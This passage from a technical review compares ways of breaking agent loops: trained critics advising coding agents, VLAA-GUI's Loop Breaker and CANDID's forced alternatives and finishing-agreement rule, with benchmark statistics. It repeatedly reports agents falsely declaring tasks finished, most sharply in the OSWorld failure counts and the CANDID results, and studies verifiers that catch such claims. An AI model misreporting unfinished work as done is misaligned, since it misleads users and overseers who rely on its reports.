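After the first training stage, Gandhi and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to assess a sample of 132 critiques. It rated 67% of Opus's critiques as both correct and specific about what to do next, compared with 29% of the small critic's. It rated another 53% of the small critic's critiques as pointing in the right direction but too vague, and 18% as wrong.

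The small critic was much better at recognising loops than errors in general. Measured against Opus's error labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91 for repeated steps and 0.74 across all errors. Identifying what the agent should do instead was harder, and the second training stage was meant to improve this.

Training greatly changed the content of the critiques. Of the 354 errors the untrained 8B critic reported, 330 were insufficient checking, for which it advised running the test script. In one Django task, the agent kept using a command that inserted another copy of the same method each time. A trained critic identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and advised the agent to rewrite the section a different way. The agent then solved the task.

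More frequent advice doesn't make up for poor advice. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to check a coding agent's actions before they run. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model intervened 242 times. The researchers judged 109 of these interventions helpful and 27 harmful, and the agent solved 22 tasks instead of 15. They also tried SWE-PRM, an earlier critic whose prompt Gandhi and colleagues adapted, on an untrained model of the same size. It intervened 284 times, but only three interventions were helpful, and the agent solved 10 tasks.

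Zhao and colleagues also tested the published 4B critic from *Steer, Don't Solve* with two other agents. Qwen3-Coder went from 15 solved tasks to 14, and Devstral from 10 to 12. A gain of 5.6 points would be about three tasks, so the test can't rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support larger benefits. The agents could take at most 100 steps, so if the warning was still set to appear after step 100, the critic never received it.

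### Broad guidance or concrete commands

To test the effect of limiting Opus to broad guidance, Gandhi and colleagues also gave it a prompt that allowed commands and code. With the more detailed advice, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of tasks instead of 26.8%, and Qwen3-Next-80B solved 48.0% instead of 38.2%.

Much of the difference came from the agent copying the critic's code. In a sample of 50 tasks with a review every five steps, 23 submitted patches had more than 30% of their lines copied directly from the critic. With broad guidance, only one patch did. In one task, Opus wrote out the corrected code and the agent transcribed it into a successful patch. In another, Opus suggested either changing existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the new class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed.

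An 8B critic, by contrast, did better when trained on broad advice than on detailed advice, by 1.2 points with Qwen3-32B and 0.6 points with Qwen3-Next-80B. Gandhi and colleagues explain that a small model can't reliably work out code for a larger one. That is plausible, but the differences are only six and three tasks.

The trained critics also told the agent where to look, which their prompt forbids. In a SymPy task, the agent kept failing to run its code because a package was missing. The critic gave useful strategic advice, which was to read the source directly, but it also named the function, the file and line 472. The agent submitted a correct patch five steps later. Some of the success of "broad" guidance may therefore come from specific hints.

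A concrete command can help a looping agent change course. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran eight searches in a row with an option its search tool didn't support. It had also hidden the error messages, so each search seemed to find nothing. The critic pointed this out and supplied a working command. The agent copied it, found the right file and eventually solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without the critic. Vaguer advice, such as "Try a different search", might only have led the agent to change the search term and keep the faulty option.

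### Advice that becomes part of the loop

A scheduled critic can get stuck along with the agent. In another Django task, the trained critic correctly reported at step 60 that the agent was repeatedly viewing the same code, and pointed it to a particular function. At step 100, the critic reported the same loop and pointed the agent to the same function. It commented 13 times, but the agent had stopped acting on the advice.

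An earlier version of *Steer, Don't Solve* suggests that this is not an isolated case. It included the agent CWM-32B, which is not among the six in the current version. With a trained critic, CWM-32B solved more tasks, but the share of its runs with a loop rose from 13.6% to 31.0%, and its average run grew from 42 steps to 72. A model-assisted review attributed 78% of the stuck runs to the critic, most often because it kept repeating nearly the same demand.

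The critic's input includes its earlier comments, so it could detect that they aren't working, but nothing in the harness makes it change them. SupervisorAgent limits how long ineffective advice can continue by allowing only two pieces of advice per subtask. Mei and colleagues discard a suggestion that repeats one from the last six turns. Their critic also records one open problem at a time, with a fixed test for when it is solved. It checks separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem went away. In one example, an agent added the suggested check to its code, but the test still failed.

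Checking the critic's work with a second model call also seems to help. This call rejects unsupported advice before the agent sees it and checks that a problem is solved before the critic closes it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the critic raised success by 7.9 points with these checks and by 2.6 without them.

### Advice, knowledge or the warning?

In runs with a critic, the agent receives advice, the advice comes from another model that may know things the agent doesn't, and late in the run the advice may include a warning about the step limit. Comparing these runs with runs that have no critic can't show how much each of these factors contributes to any difference in results.

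The warning could matter most for agents that often fail to submit. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of runs without a critic and 83.4% with its best critic, so part of its 16-point gain may come from submitting work it would otherwise have lost. But the critic also advises the agent to submit earlier in the run if it has a verified fix. For GPT-OSS-20B, even the untrained critic raised submissions from 58.4% to 98.8%. The agent solved only 6.8% of tasks with that critic, less than half the share it solved with the best trained one.

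The warning can explain very little of the improvement in other agents. o3-mini already submitted a patch in 99.4% of runs, and Qwen3-32B submitted less often with its best critic than without one but solved more tasks. Sending the agent the warning at step 100 without any critic would measure the warning's effect directly.

The critics' extra knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains. Opus is far stronger than the agents it advised. The small critics learned from Opus on tasks from the same software projects as the test, although no task appeared in both sets. On 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, the 8B critic raised two agents' success rates by 2.0 percentage points each, compared with 5.0 and 5.2 in the main test. The gains may have been smaller because the critic had learned facts about the projects in the main test, or because the new tasks were harder. Without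 the critic, the agents solved only 1.3% and 9.7% of them.

Mei and colleagues found that a critic can help even if it knows no more than the agent. When they used the same model as both agent and critic on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, success rose by 6.2 points for both Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the critic requires extra computation, and they did not compare this with using the same amount of computation for more attempts. The critic's knowledge mattered much more when the agent was weak. On two other benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from criticising itself and at least 12.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic.

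As with Reflexion, only a placebo comment could show how much the interruption itself helps. The untrained critic is only a rough substitute, because some of its advice was useful and some harmful. It produced about half of the trained critic's gain for GLM-4.7-Flash and almost none of it for Qwen3-Next-80B. For most agents, the content of the critiques therefore seems to matter more than the interruption.

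### Tasks gained and tasks lost

A net gain can hide tasks that the agent failed with the critic but would have solved without it. Counts inferred from the published significance tests show that Qwen3-32B gained 40 tasks with its best critic and lost 12, o3-mini gained 66 and lost 14, and GLM-4.7-Flash gained 97 and lost 17. Some of these results would probably have changed in a rerun even without the critic.

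*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff with the formula that Zhang applied to revised answers. Here r is the share of failures that the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. For o3-mini, r is about 16% and d is about 15%, and the critic helps because the agent fails 81% of its tasks without it. If r and d stayed the same for an agent that solved 75% of its tasks without the critic, adding the critic would lower its success rate by about 7 percentage points.

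With a GPT-5.6 Sol critic, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 75.3% to 79.3% on 100 difficult coding tasks in Mei and colleagues' experiments. Other agents may not see the same gain, since Vasudev and colleagues found that one critic can have very different effects on different agents. Their critic predicted failure accurately, and the harness responded by either warning the agent or undoing its last action. On HotPotQA questions, the better of the two responses left GLM-4.7 at about 70% correct but cut MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%.

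The paper recommends running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it, to estimate r and d for the agent. With a weak agent, the estimate of d will be very uncertain because the critic has few successes to spoil. In the paper's ALFWorld pilot, the agent solved only about 11% of the 50 tasks without a critic, or five or six per run.

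## Stepwise pressure to change method: VLAA-GUI's Loop Breaker

A critic can keep giving the same advice long after the agent has stopped acting on it. *VLAA-GUI*, released in April 2026 by a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz and its collaborators, instead demands a bigger change each time an agent operating desktop software stays stuck. Its *Loop Breaker* first requires a different way of performing the action, then requires a different strategy, and finally bars the repeated action.

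The main agent, called the Manager, looks at a screenshot and chooses one action, such as a click or a key press. It describes the action's target in words, and a separate model turns the description into screen coordinates. The Manager can also give work to a Coding Agent, which runs Python or shell commands, or to a Search Agent, which looks up instructions online. The Manager therefore often has several ways to do the same thing, and the Loop Breaker relies on this.

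### Two counters and three levels

The first counter tracks repeated actions. Once the agent has tried the same action on the same target twice and the screen looks the same, the agent must switch to another mode of interaction, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a mouse click.

The second counter tracks recurring screens. If the agent sees the same screen three times without progress, it must change its whole strategy, for example by editing a file with code instead of going through the menus.

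The third level uses a judge, called the Reflection Agent, instead of a counter. After every action, the judge reads the trajectory, including the screenshots and the Manager's reasoning, and returns either KEEP or SWITCH. If it returns SWITCH, the harness adds a directive to the Manager's context that bars the repeated action on the next step.

Suppose the agent has to freeze the first row of a spreadsheet so that it stays visible during scrolling. It tries to click the "View" menu but just misses, and nothing opens. It tries again and misses again. The first counter has reached two, so the agent switches to the keyboard and presses Alt+V. Suppose that has no effect either. The agent has now seen the same screen after three actions, so it must give up on the menu. If it clicks "View" again anyway, the judge should return SWITCH, and the directive then bars that click. The agent gives the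 job to the Coding Agent, which freezes the row with a script.

The levels don't have to come in this order. The judge runs after every action, so it can require a change before either counter reaches its threshold. The first two levels could also trigger at the same time, because two failed clicks leave three identical screenshots, one from before the first click and one from after each. The published rules don't specify whether the first screenshot counts. If it does, the agent in the example would have to abandon the menu before trying the keyboard.

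VLAA-GUI's threshold of two is low compared with the four repeats that OpenHands allows, but a false alarm also does less harm. If a program is merely slow to open a window, the agent loses perhaps one step by trying a shortcut, whereas OpenHands would end the run. Under another VLAA-GUI rule, the agent should wait a second and look again before repeating an action that seems to have done nothing.

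### Which parts the harness enforces

UCSC-VLAA contrasts the Loop Breaker with "bolt-on reflection that the agent is free to ignore", but the published prompts only partly support this contrast. Both counters are instructions in the Manager's prompt, under a heading that labels them mandatory. The Manager must itself detect that nothing changed, count how often this has happened and apply the rule. If it loses count, the first two levels don't take effect.

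The harness does more at the third level, where it runs the judge whether or not the Manager wants a review and adds the directive to the context. The Manager still chooses the next action. The prompt instructs it to obey the directive, but nothing in the published description shows the harness blocking a click that the directive forbids. The configuration file in UCSC-VLAA's code repository has a section for loop handling, so the code may enforce more than the prompts show.

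In the same system, the Manager's claim that a task is finished must pass a second model call, the Completeness Verifier. If the Verifier rejects the claim, the run continues and the Manager receives the reasons.

The difference between a request and a gate could matter most for weak models. *CANDID* reports that a small model often repeated its action after receiving text feedback modelled on the Loop Breaker.

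The prompt's wording also determines which loops the agent can recognise. On the project page, the second level applies when a screen recurs three times, but the prompt requires three identical screens in a row. An agent that keeps opening and closing a menu alternates between two screens, so it never sees the same one three times in a row. Under the prompt's wording, only the judge could catch this loop.

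An early version of the prompt also let the agent declare the task impossible after three identical screens. The later version requires separate evidence, which makes sense because an agent can get stuck in a menu even when the task is possible. Some test tasks really are impossible, such as making Python 4 the default version, but the agent should recognise this from evidence such as the fact that Python 4 doesn't exist.

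### Deciding that nothing has changed

Software could compare the screenshots instead of leaving this to the Manager. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who alter the screen between an agent's screenshot and its click. The defence counts the pixels whose brightness has clearly changed and cancels the action if they exceed 0.2% of the screen. A blinking cursor, a clock and similar background activity change less than 0.05% of pixels per second, so they don't trigger it.

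That threshold would be too high for a loop detector to use alone. VLAA-GUI's screenshots measure 1920 × 1080 pixels, so 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, roughly ten times the area of a 20 × 20 checkbox. Ticking the box would therefore register as no change. The harness would also need to compare the area around the click separately, as the defence does.

Neither a model nor a pixel count can detect an effect that doesn't appear on the screen. For example, copying text to the clipboard usually changes nothing visible, even when it is what the agent needed to do.

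### Results with and without the Loop Breaker

The researchers removed the Loop Breaker from the full system and reran it on OSWorld, which has 361 usable tasks on a Linux desktop, and WindowsAgentArena, which has 154 tasks on Windows.

| Test and model | Step limit | Without Loop Breaker | With Loop Breaker | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 62.70% | 64.13% | +1.43 |
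| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% | +1.44 |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% | +0.04 |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 49.30% | 43.15% | −6.15 |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% | +4.24 |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% | +1.82 |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 52.6% | 60.4% | +7.8 |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55.8% | 61.0% | +5.2 |

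Two of these gains are uncertain even apart from chance. An early version of the results also gave Gemini's 50-step score on OSWorld as 61.68%, which would reduce the gain to 2.78 points. On WindowsAgentArena at 50 steps, the scores for the six types of application imply 83 solved tasks without the Loop Breaker, or 53.9% instead of 52.6%, so the gain there may be about 6.5 points instead of 7.8.

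The tests remove all three levels together, so they can't show whether the counters or the judge helped. The researchers also set the thresholds by hand and didn't try others.

VLAA-GUI measured loops on OSWorld with a limit of 100 steps. It defines "wasted steps" as the share of all steps that the agent spent in a detected loop.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.6, without and with | Gemini 3 Flash, without and with |
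|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a loop | 7.2%, 5.0% | 12.5%, 10.6% |
| Failed tasks with a loop | 12.1%, about 9% | 20.7%, 16.2% |
| Wasted steps | 3.2%, 2.1% | 4.9%, 2.8% |

For Gemini, the share of tasks with a loop fell by about 15%, while wasted steps fell by 43%. So the Loop Breaker seems to have shortened Gemini's loops more than it prevented them, as one would expect from a method that acts only after the agent has begun to repeat itself.

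By these figures, preventing every failure with a loop would have raised Gemini's success rate by at most 6.8 points. Without the Loop Breaker, Gemini failed about 33% of tasks, and 20.7% of those failures contained a loop, so failures with a loop made up about 6.8% of all tasks. The Loop Breaker reduced that share to about 5.1%, a drop of 1.8 points, which matches the rise in success. Nearly half of Gemini's runs with a loop had succeeded even without the Loop Breaker.

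### Why the model and the step limit matter

The Loop Breaker has less room to improve stronger models. By the same calculation, Sonnet could have gained at most 3.4 points at 100 steps. Its failures with a loop fell by somewhat less than one point, but its overall success rate hardly changed. Some of the runs that no longer looped may have failed for another reason.

A higher step limit makes each loop less harmful. Suppose a task needs 40 useful steps and the agent wastes 20 in a loop. It can still finish within 100 steps, but with a limit of 50 it fails, and a quick intervention could save the run. Accordingly, Gemini's gain on OSWorld was larger at 50 steps than at 100.

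The loss at 15 steps doesn't fit this pattern. The researchers explain that changing the mode or strategy itself takes steps, which Gemini couldn't spare. Trying a shortcut and then setting up a script might use three steps, a fifth of the budget. Sonnet, which needs fewer steps for the same work, still gained slightly.

This may not be the full explanation. Without the Loop Breaker, only 12.5% of Gemini's runs contained a loop even with 100 steps available, and many of those runs failed anyway. A net loss of 6 points at 15 steps therefore suggests that the Loop Breaker also disrupted runs that weren't looping. It could do this often, because the judge reviews every action and the prompt pushes the agent to change course after two apparent failures.

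### Differences that could be chance

An agent can solve a task once and fail it on the next try. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on OSWorld tasks. It succeeded in 70.2% of runs but solved only 61.2% of the tasks all three times.

These figures would arise if 24% of tasks were coin flips and the agent always got the same result on the rest. The standard deviation of a single score on 361 tasks would then be

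√(0.24 × 0.25 / 361) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

It would be about 1.8 points for the difference between two scores, so a difference of up to about 3.6 points could easily be chance. On OSWorld, all three of Sonnet's gains and Gemini's gain at 100 steps are well below that threshold. Gemini's gain at 50 steps is only just above it, and the loss at 15 steps is the clearest result. For the 154 Windows tasks, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 5.5 points, which makes the 7.8-point gain fairly convincing and the corrected figure of about 6.5 points less so.

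The estimate is rough, because Gemini may vary more than Sonnet, but direct measurements are similar. In *CANDID*, the standard deviation over five OSWorld runs ranged from about 0.7 to 2.2 points for small models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Small changes to the test can affect results as much as the Loop Breaker does. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs, Sonnet's success rate was 67.5% instead of 70.2%. That 2.7-point drop is larger than the drop from removing the Loop Breaker in any of the Sonnet tests.

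A better comparison would look at individual tasks. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use, ignores every task whose result stayed the same. If b tasks improved and c got worse, it calculates (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Gemini's gain of 4.24 points on OSWorld is about 15 tasks. If it gained 15 and lost none, the value is 15, which is strong evidence of improvement. If it gained 40 and lost 25, the value is only 3.5. Both cases give the same published totals, so the totals can't show which is closer to what happened.

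### Fewer actions but more model calls

The step limits count the Manager's actions but not the judge's calls. The researchers measured both on 60 OSWorld tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 100 steps. They started from a basic version of the system without the Verifier, the Loop Breaker or the Search Agent.

Adding only the Loop Breaker raised the score from 65.05% to 69.00%, a gain of about two tasks that could easily be due to chance. The average number of actions per task fell from 16.8 to 14.3, but the number of model calls rose from 28.4 to at least 41.5. The Loop Breaker may therefore cost more to run even though it saves steps. A fair test would give the basic version the same number of calls, such as by letting it retry some tasks. Calling the judge only when a counter reaches its threshold would cost less.

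### Most failures end in a false claim of success

With the full system and a limit of 100 steps, Sonnet failed about 99 OSWorld tasks and wrongly declared 91 of them finished. Gemini did the same in 100 of about 116 failures. Some of these runs may have looped earlier, but most failed runs contained no loop, so a better Loop Breaker could not have prevented those failures.

False claims also help explain why the benefit depends on the budget. At 50 steps, about 65 of Gemini's failures did not end in a false claim, compared with 16 at 100 steps. Many of the 65 probably ran out of steps. Saving steps can help runs like these, but not runs that end early because the agent falsely claims to have finished.

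In one OSWorld task, the agent had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed the colour in one master slide, the template that controls the design of other slides, and declared the task finished. The Verifier rejected this because the number was still grey and the agent hadn't saved the file. The Search Agent then found advice to check for other master slides, and the agent discovered a second one. It changed the colour there but again declared success without saving. After another rejection it saved the file, and the Verifier accepted the result. The first false claim came after a normal sequence of edits, so a loop rule would have had no repeated action to detect.

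The Verifier catches only some of these claims. At 100 steps, adding it reduced Sonnet's false claims from 105 to 91 and raised its score from 68.81% to 71.67%, a larger gain than the Loop Breaker's. With Gemini at 50 steps, however, the system scored 66.00% without the Verifier and 63.14% with it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but extra checks also use up steps, and Gemini had a lower step limit.

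## Asking for a different action or forcing one: the CANDID comparison

When the Loop Breaker forbids an action, the agent can still repeat it. With a *forced alternative*, the harness removes the repeated action from the agent's choices. *CANDID*, released in November 2026, compares written warnings with forced alternatives in agents that operate a desktop through screenshots. It uses three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor: Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenCUA-7B. The number before the "B" is the model's parameter count in billions.

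### What the agent does after a warning

The CANDID comparison includes a verbal warning modelled on the Loop Breaker. Before each action, Qwen3-VL-30B reviews its own recent steps. If the model finds a loop, the harness adds a note to the next prompt. The note contains the evidence, a list of actions to avoid, a suggested new direction and an instruction that the next action must be different, but nothing enforces that instruction.

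After a warning, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases. For example, one agent kept trying to turn on a toggle switch, and in its reflection it restated the instruction without suggesting another way to do it.

The run still failed in 92.8% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of the warning. Agents loop more on tasks they find hard, so most of these runs would probably have failed anyway. Even with forced alternatives, 158 of the 192 tasks (82%) in which the harness confirmed a loop failed. The 92.8% may also count a run once per warning, in which case a failed run with ten warnings would count ten times as much as a successful run with one.

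The 61.5% has no comparison group either, so we can't tell how often the agent would have repeated itself without the warning. Gumaan ran a controlled comparison on a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 24 simulated office tasks such as looking up a contact. One harness added an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Another blocked the last token of a call whenever the text before it matched a failed call, so the model couldn't write that call again.

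| Harness | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Failed calls blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Blocking clearly reduced repetition, but the agent didn't solve more tasks. With the instruction, the drop in repeats could be due to chance, but the agent solved four more tasks. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why, but suggests the instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

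A warning may also come too late. In two of Gumaan's small models, a call that had failed twice was typically about 28 times as likely to come next as one that had failed once. By the time a detector has counted three repeats, the context may already make a fourth very likely.

### How CANDID replaces the action

CANDID checks each action before it runs:

1. A fixed rule compares the proposed action with the last five. It flags the third action of the same type within 80 pixels of the same spot, the third scroll or wait, and the third identical key press or text entry. It also looks for cycles of two to four actions and for explanations that the agent repeats word for word.
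2. The same model checks whether the agent is really stuck. It sees the task, the screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action. The harness doesn't reveal which rule raised the alarm, because that could bias the answer.
3. If the model confirms the loop, the harness asks it for four new actions. It uses a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random.
4. The harness discards invalid actions, duplicates, claims that the task is finished and anything that matches the loop. An action of the same type counts as a match unless its target is more than 80 pixels away. Key presses have no target on the screen, so if the agent is stuck on one key press, the harness discards them all.
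5. If one action is left, the harness executes it. If several are left, the model picks one and can't invent another. If none is left, the harness executes the original action.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps pressing Ctrl+V to paste a web address, but nothing happens because the clipboard is empty. When the researchers sampled other actions from the same situation, one was to type the address directly.

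Suppose the agent has pressed Ctrl+V twice and proposes it a third time. The rule flags this before the action runs, and the model confirms that nothing has appeared on the screen. The four samples are Ctrl+V, Ctrl+V again, Ctrl+C to copy the address from a document, and typing the address. The harness discards the first three because they are key presses. It then executes the remaining sample, typing the address, and the loop ends.

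However, copying the address could have been a sensible repair, and the filter can't distinguish it from another useless key press. If no sample had typed the address, the harness would have discarded copying, the best available action, and pressed Ctrl+V again.

### How often an alternative exists

Forcing works only if the model can produce a better action than the one it keeps repeating. At 2,496 points where Qwen3-VL-30B was in a confirmed loop, the four sampled actions all differed in 47.7% of cases and were all identical in only 8.4%. This suggests that the model often has other actions available.

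However, two clicks a few pixels apart count as different actions here. In 83.9% of cases, all four samples were the same type of action, such as four clicks or four key presses.

After filtering, the harness had no alternatives left in 42.9% of the loops and fell back on the original action. The published counts imply that it had exactly one alternative left in 15.3% and two or more in 41.8%.

Forcing changed the next action in 57.1% of loops, while after a verbal warning the agent changed the type or target of its action in only 35.7%. The comparison is rough because the loops came from different runs and the harness detected them differently, but the gap is large.

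Doubling the number of samples from four to eight barely improved success. If each sample had the same independent probability p of being unusable, all four would be unusable with probability p⁴. The observed rate of 42.9% gives p = 0.81, so with eight samples the chance of finding no usable alternative would fall to 0.81⁸, or about 18%. One likely reason the extra samples helped so little is that p varies between loops. In some loops the model readily proposes something else, while in others it makes the same mistake almost every time.

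### Results on OSWorld

The main comparison used Qwen3-VL-30B on the 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Method | Average success | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.31% | 5 |
| Verbal loop warning | 36.98% | 4 |
| Verbal check when the agent claims to have finished | 34.22% | 3 |
| Both verbal methods | 35.84% | 3 |
| Written self-guidance before every step | 33.30% | 1 |
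| Full CANDID | 38.80% | 5 |

CANDID's gain of 3.49 percentage points is about 13 more solved tasks per run. The standard deviation between runs was 0.65 points without an intervention and 1.24 with CANDID, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.65²/5 + 1.24²/5) ≈ 0.63 points.

The gain is more than five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. CANDID's lead of 1.82 points over the verbal warning is less certain. If the runs with a warning varied as much as those with CANDID, the lead would be about 2.2 times its standard error.

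The verbal warning probably helped a little too, since it raised success by 1.67 points. Self-guidance, in which the model writes advice to itself before every step, did two points worse than no intervention. That result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence of harm.

Full CANDID also includes a rule about when the agent may finish, which has nothing to do with loops, so to compare forcing with warning fairly we need the effect of loop recovery alone. With only loop recovery, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 32.82% to 34.84% with 50 steps and from 33.41% to 35.42% with 100.

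Forced alternatives therefore added about two points for the 8B model, while the warning added 1.7 points for the 30B model. The models differ, so these figures can't show which method is better, but full CANDID's lead probably overstates the advantage of forcing a different action to break a loop.

The researchers also tried CANDID on WindowsAgentArena. With it, the 30B model solved five more tasks and the 8B model two more, but with only one run per condition, both gains could be due to chance.

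### Requiring agreement before finishing

The finishing rule applies the same idea to false claims of success. When the agent proposes to end the task, the harness samples four more actions from the same situation. It accepts the claim only if every valid sample also proposes to finish. Otherwise, it removes the option to finish and executes a different action.

The verbal version, modelled on VLAA-GUI's Completeness Verifier, only tells the agent what is missing. After a rejection, the agent again claimed to have finished in 73.4% of cases.

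Unanimity is a much stricter test than a majority vote. If each new sample has a 90% chance of proposing to finish, a majority will nearly always agree, but all four will agree only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In tests with OpenCUA-7B and a limit of 100 steps, majority voting overturned 5.5% of the agent's claims, while unanimity overturned 49.9%.

| Rule for OpenCUA-7B | Tasks solved | False claims per run | Runs that reached the limit |
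|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.06% | 241 | 19 |
| Majority | 27.24% | 232 | 29 |
| Unanimity | 30.60% | 172 | 65 |

In one of these runs, the agent attached a document to an email and declared the task finished with the message still open. Three of the four new samples proposed clicking "Send", so the harness rejected the claim and the agent clicked "Send".

The gain of 4.5 points is more than twice what loop recovery achieved with Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers chose which parts of CANDID to apply to each model based on how it fails. In preliminary runs, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated its previous action in 32% of steps, compared with 7% for OpenCUA-7B. When Qwen3-VL-8B claimed to have finished, its samples agreed 88% of the time, so a unanimity rule would rarely have changed anything. OpenCUA-7B's samples agreed on such claims only 41% of the time.

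### From loops to false claims of success

The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-30B with loop recovery alone, with the finishing rule alone, and with both. Loop recovery alone reduced loops, but more runs ended in a false claim of success. The finishing rule alone reduced false claims, but more runs reached the step limit. Using both gave the highest success rate.

Some of the shift remained even with full CANDID. On average, 116.6 of 361 runs reached the step limit, down from 135.0. Successes rose by about 13, but false claims also rose, from 97.4 to 105.2. Once out of a loop, an agent can finish the task, but it can also wrongly claim to have finished.

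A false claim can mislead the user, whereas a run that stops at the limit is visibly unfinished. If every successful run ended with a claim, about 57% of the agent's claims would be correct with or without CANDID. CANDID gives the user more finished tasks, but the user still has to check the agent's claims.

Giving the agent more steps doesn't solve the problem. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 changed the unassisted success rate from 35.31% to 35.42% for Qwen3-VL-30B and from 27.21% to 26.06% for OpenCUA-7B. Fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended in false claims. For both models, CANDID's gain was slightly larger with 100 steps than with 50.

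Stronger agents also often claim to have finished when they haven't. In *CURA*, 80.7% of an agent's completion claims were correct overall, but the share fell steadily as runs got longer. In *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, the two strongest models failed mainly by declaring their work complete too early, while weaker ones mainly ran out of turns. Getting a weak agent out of its loops may therefore lead it, in some runs, to declare its work complete too early instead of running out of turns.

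### When to intervene

Sampling several actions at every step, instead of only in loops or before finishing, cut Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate to 23.48%. The average run grew from 25.6 to 36.9 steps, and 239 of the 361 runs reached the limit. False claims fell to 44, probably largely because so few runs made a claim at all.

As with self-critique, intervening at every step probably puts too many good actions at risk.

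Yu and colleagues found something similar when they let a stronger model, GLM-5.3, occasionally take over from the decision model Jev. The agent completed 74% of the navigation tasks when GLM-5.3 stepped in at random moments and 99% when it stepped in at loops, although GLM-5.3 took about the same number of actions in both cases. Part of the difference may be because each takeover lasted one action at random moments but up to two at loops.

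Lowering CANDID's threshold from three repeats to two reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate to 33.04%, barely above the rate without an intervention. The lower threshold probably interrupted useful repetition.

CANDID raised the average running time by about 10%, from 359 to 396 seconds per task, and the number of input tokens by 19%. This is a modest increase, given that loop recovery ran in more than a quarter of all steps. The average run took slightly fewer steps, at 24.4. Because the agent solved more tasks, the running time per solved task stayed almost the same, at about 1,020 seconds.

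### How fair the comparison is

The verbal warning is adapted from the Loop Breaker but leaves out much of it, including the separate levels and the option to hand the job to a Coding Agent. The original UCSC-VLAA system also ran on stronger models. The results therefore show that a simplified warning often fails with a small model, but they provide little evidence about how well the original would work with a large one.

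The small model also has to diagnose its own loop, and its written advice can be wrong, just as stored reflections can. A warning from a stronger critic might have worked better.

CANDID doesn't test forcing a different action without a written warning, either. When the harness samples new actions, it adds a note to the prompt much like the verbal warning, including what to avoid and what to try instead. The experiment therefore compares a warning alone with a warning plus extra samples, a higher temperature and a filter. Success rose as the number of samples increased from one to four, so the extra samples seem to help. Drawing four samples without filtering out repeated actions would show how much the filter adds.

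The researchers also chose which parts of CANDID to use for each model. They made this choice before the main tests and based it on how the models behaved, not on their success rates, which limits the bias. But they didn't adapt the verbal methods to each model in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies on a Qwen3-8B agent, and neither helped. One had the agent write a reflection after getting stuck. The other, a duplicate blocker, refused the repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent solved 24.3% of tasks with reflection, about as many as with the blocker or with no intervention. CANDID may do better because it replaces the action instead of only refusing it.

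### When forcing fails

Forcing fails if every sampled action repeats the mistake. The harness then executes the original action, and the agent stays in the loop. CANDID doesn't escalate by calling a stronger model or ending the run, for example, so the agent can keep looping until it reaches its step limit. Its detection rule also misses cycles of more than four actions.

The alternative can also be worse than the repeated action. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B was installing Miniconda and kept pressing Enter to read through the licence. The rule flagged the repetition. The model confirmed a loop, although the evidence it gave was that the licence text was scrolling, which suggests that Enter was working. It then recommended answering "n" or "no" to skip the licence. Three of the four samples were key presses, so the harness discarded them and executed the fourth, which typed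 "n".

The researchers present this as a successful redirection, and the agent did stop pressing Enter. But refusing a licence normally cancels an installation. Pressing Enter until the licence ended and then accepting it would probably have been better, and the filter blocked the Enter presses this required.

Even when forcing a different action removes nearly all repetition, the agent may not make progress. In Yu and colleagues' navigation task, replacing repeated actions with Jev's next-best choice cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but the agent completed only 62% of the tasks. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions at each loop, 282 excess repeats remained, but the agent completed 97% of the tasks because the replacement actions were much better.

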